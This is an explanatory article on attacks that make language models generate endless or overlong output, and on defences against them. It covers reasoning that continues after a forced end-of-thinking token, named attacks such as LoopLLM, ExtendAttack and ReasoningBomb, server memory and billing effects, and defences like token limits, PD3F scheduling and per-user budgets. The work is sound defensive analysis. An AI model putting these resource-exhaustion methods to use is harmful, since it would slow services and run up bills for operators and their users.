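| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The models never produced a second end token when they closed their reasoning themselves. They produced one more often when the program had cut more of their reasoning. On one set of problems, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in about 40% of the responses that had lost at least 90% of their reasoning. "Wait" appeared often in the text before the second token but hardly ever after it. Answers with a second token were typically at least twice as long as those without one, and in one case 22 times as long.

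These rates probably understate the problem, because a model can reason in its answer without producing a second end-of-thinking token. When the program skipped the reasoning phase entirely, Qwen3 14B never produced a second one, but its answers averaged 2,903 tokens instead of 822.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave too little attention to the inserted token. Attention sets how much each earlier token influences the next one, and it also uses a softmax. Adding a number $\alpha$ to one token's attention score multiplies that token's odds by $e^\alpha$, just as a logit bias does for an output token. With $\alpha=4$, a token that had 1% of the attention gets about 36%. On the larger DeepSeek model, this bias cut the rate of second end tokens under the first method from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answers. Inserting the token twice worked almost as well.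 On QwQ-32B, a weaker bias had little effect, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

The continued reasoning was often useful because the program had cut the DeepSeek model's reasoning too early, and the model was making up for it. Among the MATH-500 responses in which the model had kept reasoning, the stronger attention lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%.

Koh and colleagues also banned the end-of-thinking token during the answer. This kept the model from producing the token a second time, but it still reasoned in its answers. Their average length grew from 1,252 tokens to 2,189, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%.

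The token that ends a response works like a switch because the software stops generating when it detects it. The end-of-thinking token doesn't halt any program; it becomes part of the text, and the model predicts what follows. When the model produces this token itself, its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, so an answer is the natural continuation. If a program inserts the token halfway through a calculation, continuing the calculation may be just as natural as answering.

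Ordinary words can affect a model's output more than the token that ends its thinking. In *s1*, preventing the model from ending its reasoning improved results only when the software also added a word such as "Wait". In Koh and colleagues' tests, adding a phrase that announced the answer just before the inserted end token reduced how often a second end token appeared from 16.3% to 0.1%.

Muennighoff and colleagues report that budget forcing kept the reasoning within its limit every time, but they counted only the tokens before the end-of-thinking token. A model that keeps reasoning after that token can meet its reasoning budget exactly and still generate thousands of extra tokens in the answer.

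## When endless output harms a service, and what limits it

A single long response rarely does much damage, because the token limit caps its length. Endless output causes an outage or a large bill when a service has too little time, memory or money to spare for the extra tokens. How soon that happens depends largely on how the operator configures the service.

### The limit sets the multiple

Papers on these attacks usually report how many times longer the output became. If every response reaches the token limit, that multiple is the limit divided by the normal response length.

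The small Llama 2 model that Geiping and colleagues attacked normally wrote 128 tokens per response. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no attack could have made a response more than 32 times that length. A limit of 512 tokens would have reduced the maximum to 4 times the normal length without cutting off any of the normal responses in that test.

According to Gu and colleagues, how many times longer the output can get depends on the deployment rather than the attack. Many operators set the output limit far higher than they need. Gu and colleagues cite a count from NMTSloth, a 2022 attack on translation models, which found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens. If a translation normally takes 20 tokens, a limit of 600 lets an attacker make it 30 times as long.

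### From a longer response to a late one

Writing the output is only part of what a service does. It may also search documents or check the request, and an attack on output length doesn't slow those steps. If writing normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time and the attack makes it *A* times slower, the whole response becomes slower by a factor of

$$1+f(A-1)$$

Suppose an answer normally takes two seconds, of which the model spends 1.5 writing 128 tokens, so *f* is 0.75. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, *A* can reach 32 and the answer can take 48.5 seconds. With a limit of 512, it takes at most 6.5 seconds.

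Whether the delay matters depends on how long the user or program will wait. If *T* is the normal time and *D* the deadline, the response is late only if

$$A>1+\frac{D/T-1}{f}$$

With a deadline of ten seconds, the threshold in this example is about 6.3, or roughly 810 tokens. An operator who sets the limit below that will never miss the deadline because of long output, however good the attack is.

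Gu and colleagues illustrate the dilution with SlowTrack, an attack on driving software. It made the stage that tracks nearby objects 453.8 times slower on average, but the whole camera system only 28.4 times slower. By the formula, tracking normally takes about 6% of the system's time. A chatbot usually spends a much larger share of its time writing, so dilution protects it less.

### Other users of the same server

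The formula describes one request, but a denial-of-service attack is meant to slow other people's requests. Whether long output slows them depends on how the server divides its time.

A graphics processor has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate a token. It can use a single read to generate one token for each of many responses, so servers process requests in batches. With static batching, an older method, the server starts perhaps 16 responses together and starts no new ones until the longest has finished. A single 4,096-token response can therefore delay every request in the queue.

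vLLM and similar programs use continuous batching, in which the batch can change after every token. As soon as one response ends, a waiting request takes its place. In a batch of 16, a response that never ends occupies one place, while short requests keep passing through the other 15.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured how much this helps. They ran an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM on one graphics card, with a batch size of 16, and sent it a mixture of ordinary requests and LoopLLM attacks. Even when attacks made up 50% to 75% of the traffic, ordinary users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Later tokens arrived about 7% more slowly.

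They also derived an upper bound on the extra wait. If the server needs time $T_{\text{prompt}}$ to read the attacker's prompt and has *B* places in its batch, an ordinary user's average wait for a first token rises by at most

$$\frac{T_{\text{prompt}}}{B}$$

This bound does not depend on the length of the attacker's output, but it holds only if the server has free memory and is busy less than a fraction $1-1/B$ of the time, or about 94% for a batch of 16. Endless output can violate both conditions.

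Suppose a server can write 10,000 tokens per second and receives 50 requests per second, each normally needing 128 tokens. It then has to write 6,400 tokens per second. If responses are limited to 4,096 tokens, the server reaches capacity when about 1.8% of requests run to the limit. Above that share, requests arrive faster than the server can finish them, and the queue keeps growing. With a limit of 512 tokens, that share is about 19%.

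Waits can grow sharply even before a server is full. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a system in which small devices pass difficult inputs to a shared server. The attack multiplied demand on the server by only 2.16, but near capacity it multiplied the 99th-percentile waiting time for ordinary requests by between 2.26 and 12.8.

### When shared memory fills up

While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the response so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store is called the key-value cache, and all the responses on a server share the memory for it. The space that one token needs is

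$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{heads}\times\text{numbers per head}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

where heads are the parts of each layer that store these results. For a model with 32 layers, eight heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, this comes to about 131,000 bytes. A 128-token response then takes about 17 megabytes and a 4,096-token response about 540. A response of 65,536 tokens takes about 8.6 gigabytes, a large part of what is left on a 48-gigabyte card once it has loaded the model.

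When the server's memory is full, new requests have to wait even if the batch has free places. In a strict first-come queue, a large request that doesn't fit in memory also blocks smaller requests behind it that would fit. The server may have to remove an unfinished response from memory and rebuild its stored results later, which delays other requests.

In a longer comparison, Wang and colleagues found much larger delays than in their first test. The table gives ordinary users' average wait for a first token, in seconds:

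| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 |

LoopLLM had barely affected the Qwen model in the first test, but here it made the average wait 12 times longer. Memory is the likely reason, since the server had to interrupt unfinished responses 1,104 times. The delays were also very uneven, and on the Qwen model the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited at least 58 seconds.

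Judging by these figures, continuous batching seems to protect other users well until the server runs out of memory or computing capacity. The paper claims that existing attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers, but its own figures support this only for Engorgio. ExtendAttack made the average wait on the DeepSeek model more than 160 times longer.

Wang and colleagues also designed an attack to keep the shared memory full. In tests on vLLM's default settings, with no memory quota for each customer and no input filter, it raised average waits to between 5 and 105 seconds, depending on the model and the prompts. When they kept the attack at the same strength and moved from two graphics cards to four, the waits fell considerably, and eight cards neutralised it. A large provider therefore has more protection than a company running one model on one card, though that protection weakens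 at busy times, when ordinary requests already fill much of the memory.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

When a service charges by the token, the customer pays for everything the model writes. At $1.50 per million output tokens, a price Wang and colleagues use in their calculations, a thousand answers of 128 tokens each cost about 19 cents. If each answer ran to 65,536 tokens, the thousand would cost about $98.

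An attacker who uses their own account pays this bill, but if they send the requests through another company's chatbot, that company pays. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this "denial of wallet". The term appears in its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control.

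Faults in models have also caused large bills without an attacker. In June 2025, a developer's Google Cloud bill suddenly rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash had occasionally filled its output with repeated line-break tags up to the 65,536-token limit, according to *Gemini 2.5 Model Bug Causing Massive Bills* (jbang, 2025). Google's billing support reportedly replied that the charges matched its pricing and suggested a way to reduce the cost of normal use. Another user in the same discussion reported a $600 bill shortly after a warning that spending was approaching $100, but did not show that a loop had caused it.

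Similar failures have occurred in reasoning models. A developer who needed structured data from Gemini 3 reported in *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs* that about 30% of requests failed because the model kept checking its formatting rules until it came close to the output limit. These failures accounted for more than half of the developer's spending. That share is plausible, because if successful responses have the 4,000 tokens the developer expected, failed ones make up half of all output once they average about 9,300. The developer moved the work to OpenAI.

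The report *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* describes a lower failure rate, 3% to 5% when the user sent more than 100 prompts at once. The loops used up the whole limit, whether 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and the interface then returned the unfinished reasoning as if it were the answer. In *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a Google employee describes a coding tool in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeated the same sentences until the employee killed the process. The same instructions and tools worked well with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are all users' own accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such loops are.

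With a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra computing, but the extra output can still use up part of the user's allowance. The technology site Nokiapoweruser reported that Google reset all users' weekly quotas when it fixed a fault that made Gemini 3.5 Flash repeat itself. The site presents the reset as a chance to try the improved model, but the reset would also have restored any allowance users had lost to the repetition.

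A company that runs its own model pays for the hardware whether or not the output is useful. A runaway response on an idle machine costs little more than the electricity. If the machine is busy, the response uses capacity that employees or customers need, and the company may have to rent more machines. Endless output can also increase the bill when the hardware is rented by the hour and the software automatically adds machines as demand rises.

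### What limits on length cost

The simplest defence is a token limit that the server enforces. It has a considerable advantage over detectors because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. ReasoningBomb tested three kinds of detector, and they missed between 98.4% and 99.8% of the attacks.

A token limit also truncates legitimate answers that exceed it. A limit of 4,096 tokens would leave room for most answers to short factual questions but cut off many answers to competition mathematics problems, which averaged nearly 12,000 tokens in the ReasoningBomb tests. An operator who knows what a service is for can set a tight limit, but a general-purpose assistant needs a high limit or different limits for different tasks.

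A truncated response may also be worthless, even though the customer has paid for all of it. Limits can also turn a delay into lost work on a larger scale. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by the researchers who developed AESOP, an attack on systems of several connected models. The AESOP researchers tested batching, limited storage for waiting data, and confidence thresholds as defences on a realistic system of this kind. Under attack, these defences led either to a collapse in the amount of work completed or to the loss of 96.7% of the data.

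A separate limit on reasoning can leave room for an answer, but only if the software enforces it. The developer whose Gemini 3 requests failed reported that capping reasoning tokens seemed to have no effect and that lowering the reasoning setting did not eliminate the loops. Some models keep reasoning in the answer, so the limit also has to cover the whole response.

Other methods encourage a model to write less. Gu and colleagues report that asking for concise reasoning shortened responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's parameters, cut the reasoning on school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. These methods save money in ordinary use, but they don't guarantee short output under attack. A customer can remove an instruction to be brief, and an unusual prompt can still make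 a model trained to write less produce a long response.

Limiting the length of each response doesn't limit the total across many responses. An agent that calls a model 20 times can produce 81,920 tokens without exceeding a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Agents and long conversations therefore also need a limit on total tokens.

### Detecting loops

A program that recognises a loop can end it long before the token limit. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a loop. The LoopLLM tests showed that a rule that checks for one repeated token catches simple loops but misses most five-token cycles. A broader rule may cut off legitimate repetitive text, such as a table with many identical entries or many similar lines of code.

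Customers who cannot change the server can check responses after they arrive. For the Gemini 3 Flash fault, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview Bug* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) recommends rejecting any response that ended at the token limit and raising an alarm when reasoning makes up more than 90% of all tokens used.

The 90% check can flag correct responses and miss loops. A hard problem with 11,000 tokens of correct reasoning and a 500-token answer could trigger it. Because Gemini's total includes the prompt, a 32,000-token reasoning loop after a 5,000-token prompt would reach only 86% and pass. Both checks also come too late to save money. They keep a program from using a bad answer, but an automatic retry may add the cost of another loop.

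### Raising the stop token's score

A server can also make the stop token more likely as a response grows. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a scheduling system that gives lower priority to users whose requests look like attacks.

For every completed request, PD3F records the running time, peak memory and graphics processor use, and the lengths of the prompt and response. It then calculates two scores. The first compares the request's overall resource use with the average for normal requests. The second measures how closely its pattern of resource use resembles theirs, since a long but legitimate request may use a lot of computing and still follow a normal pattern.

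Each user has a separate queue and a reputation. In every round, the server takes requests from the users with the best reputations. Each request has two scores. If both are normal, the user's reputation improves. If one is unusual, it drops slightly, and if both are unusual, it drops in proportion to the computing used. Users who have waited a long time regain some of their lost reputation.

Reputation also determines the length at which the server starts to encourage an ending. If $S$ is the user's current reputation and $S_0$ the starting value, that length is

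$$L_u=L_{\min}+\frac{S}{S_0}\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the server's token limit and $L_{\min}$ is twice the average response length. With an average of 300 tokens and a limit of 4,096, a user who has lost half of the starting reputation gets 2,348 tokens before the server intervenes. After that point, PD3F adjusts the stop token's logit at each step. The adjustment depends on how often the model has repeated a token and how far the stop token usually ranks below the favourite.

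A new user starts with $S=S_0$, so $L_u$ equals the server's limit and PD3F doesn't shorten the first response. It also scores a request only after the response is finished. Someone who keeps opening new accounts could therefore avoid much of the penalty.

The formula for the stop token also has a weakness. It multiplies the logit by a factor, and a factor above one makes a negative logit lower. The multiplication helps only if the added bonus for repetition has first raised the logit above zero.

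Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six open models with three kinds of attack, usually with ten users sending five requests each. Compared with serving requests in the order they arrived, it completed more than four times as many normal requests per unit of time in most tests, and nearly 500% more under the AutoDoS attack. They also report that the total processing time fell by almost half. The detailed results are less even. The table shows how PD3F changed the number of requests completed per unit of time, with attack requests included in the first column:

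| Model | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +160% | +17% |
| Llama 70B | +113% | −40% |
| Mistral 7B | +116% | −5% |
| Qwen 7B | +95% | +10% |
| Qwen 14B | +27% | +21% |
| Qwen 72B | +23% | +24% |

The time fell by roughly half or more on the first four models but by only about a fifth on the two larger Qwen models. Those two improved almost as much without an attack, so little of their improvement seems to come from resisting attacks.

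Without an attack, Llama 70B took 7,916 seconds to process 50 requests with PD3F, and 4,750 seconds to process the same requests with ordinary scheduling. Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable, which is wrong for this model. This is a large slowdown for a service that is rarely attacked. All the tests ran on local servers with simulated users, so it is unknown how PD3F would handle a large provider's traffic.

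### Budgets for each user

Many services limit how many requests a user can send per minute, but this gives little protection against long output. A user allowed 60 requests per minute can obtain 7,680 tokens in that time if each response has 128, or about 3.9 million if each has 65,536. A limit on each user's total tokens or spending prevents this.

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends limits on requests, user quotas and time-outs. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition also calls for cost controls based on token counts, spending caps, and automatic cut-offs for agents. That edition places more emphasis on attackers who can cause expensive computation while spending almost nothing themselves, and it mentions reasoning models in particular.

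Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth to sixth on the list in August 2026. The rise is weak evidence that endless output has become a more common attack, because the category also covers floods of short requests and the copying of models through their APIs. Invicti also explains that a vote among practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking, while 7,714 recorded incidents determined only one-quarter.

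Token budgets work only as well as the service can tell users apart. If each free account gets 50,000 tokens a day, a person with 100 accounts gets five million a day. Wang and colleagues recommend setting limits for each real customer, including a quota on shared memory, because limits on individual accounts only slow down an attacker who has many accounts. Fairer queues also help, but a strict queueing rule can leave people with long documents waiting indefinitely.

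A single limit on all unknown users together avoids the problem of multiple accounts. In the system of small devices and a shared server, it reduced the 99th-percentile waiting time for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds. But the server also rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unknown users, up from 2.8% without the limit.

### Restricting decoder settings

Customers who cannot ban the stop token have to find a prompt that has the same effect, which is harder and less reliable. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends restricting access to logit bias and token probabilities. Its stated reason is that detailed probabilities can help someone copy a model, but restricting logit bias also removes the most direct way to prevent a stop. SambaNova similarly leaves its setting for ignoring stop tokens off unless an administrator enables it.

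Restrictions take away useful features. Customers use logit bias to keep unwanted words out of the output, and engineers need responses of a fixed length to compare the speed of different systems. A provider can keep these uses by allowing logit bias for ordinary tokens only, or by enabling the riskier settings only on a separate test server.

Other settings need upper limits as well. A 2026 security advisory, Corgea's *vLLM*, reports that vLLM had set no maximum on the number of alternative answers per request, so one request for an enormous number could block the server and exhaust its memory. A token limit on each answer would not have prevented this.

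### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of these defences use attacks designed before the defence existed. A real attacker could study the defence and change the attack. Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested any of the defences in their survey against an attacker who adapts to the defence to cause delays.

Their own survey includes a partial exception, in which researchers tried 12 simple ways of cleaning up images before a small device decides whether to pass them to a shared server. Attackers who took the cleaning into account defeated all 12, and the device again passed on at least 99.8% of the attack images. Those filters protect image systems, so the result does not carry over directly to language models. It is still a good reason for caution about PD3F's detection accuracy of over 99%, which Zhang and colleagues measured on fixed attacks.

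A token limit enforced by the server is harder to get around, because it applies to every response regardless of the prompt. An attacker can still send more requests and keep each response just below the limit, so the service also needs a usage budget for each customer.
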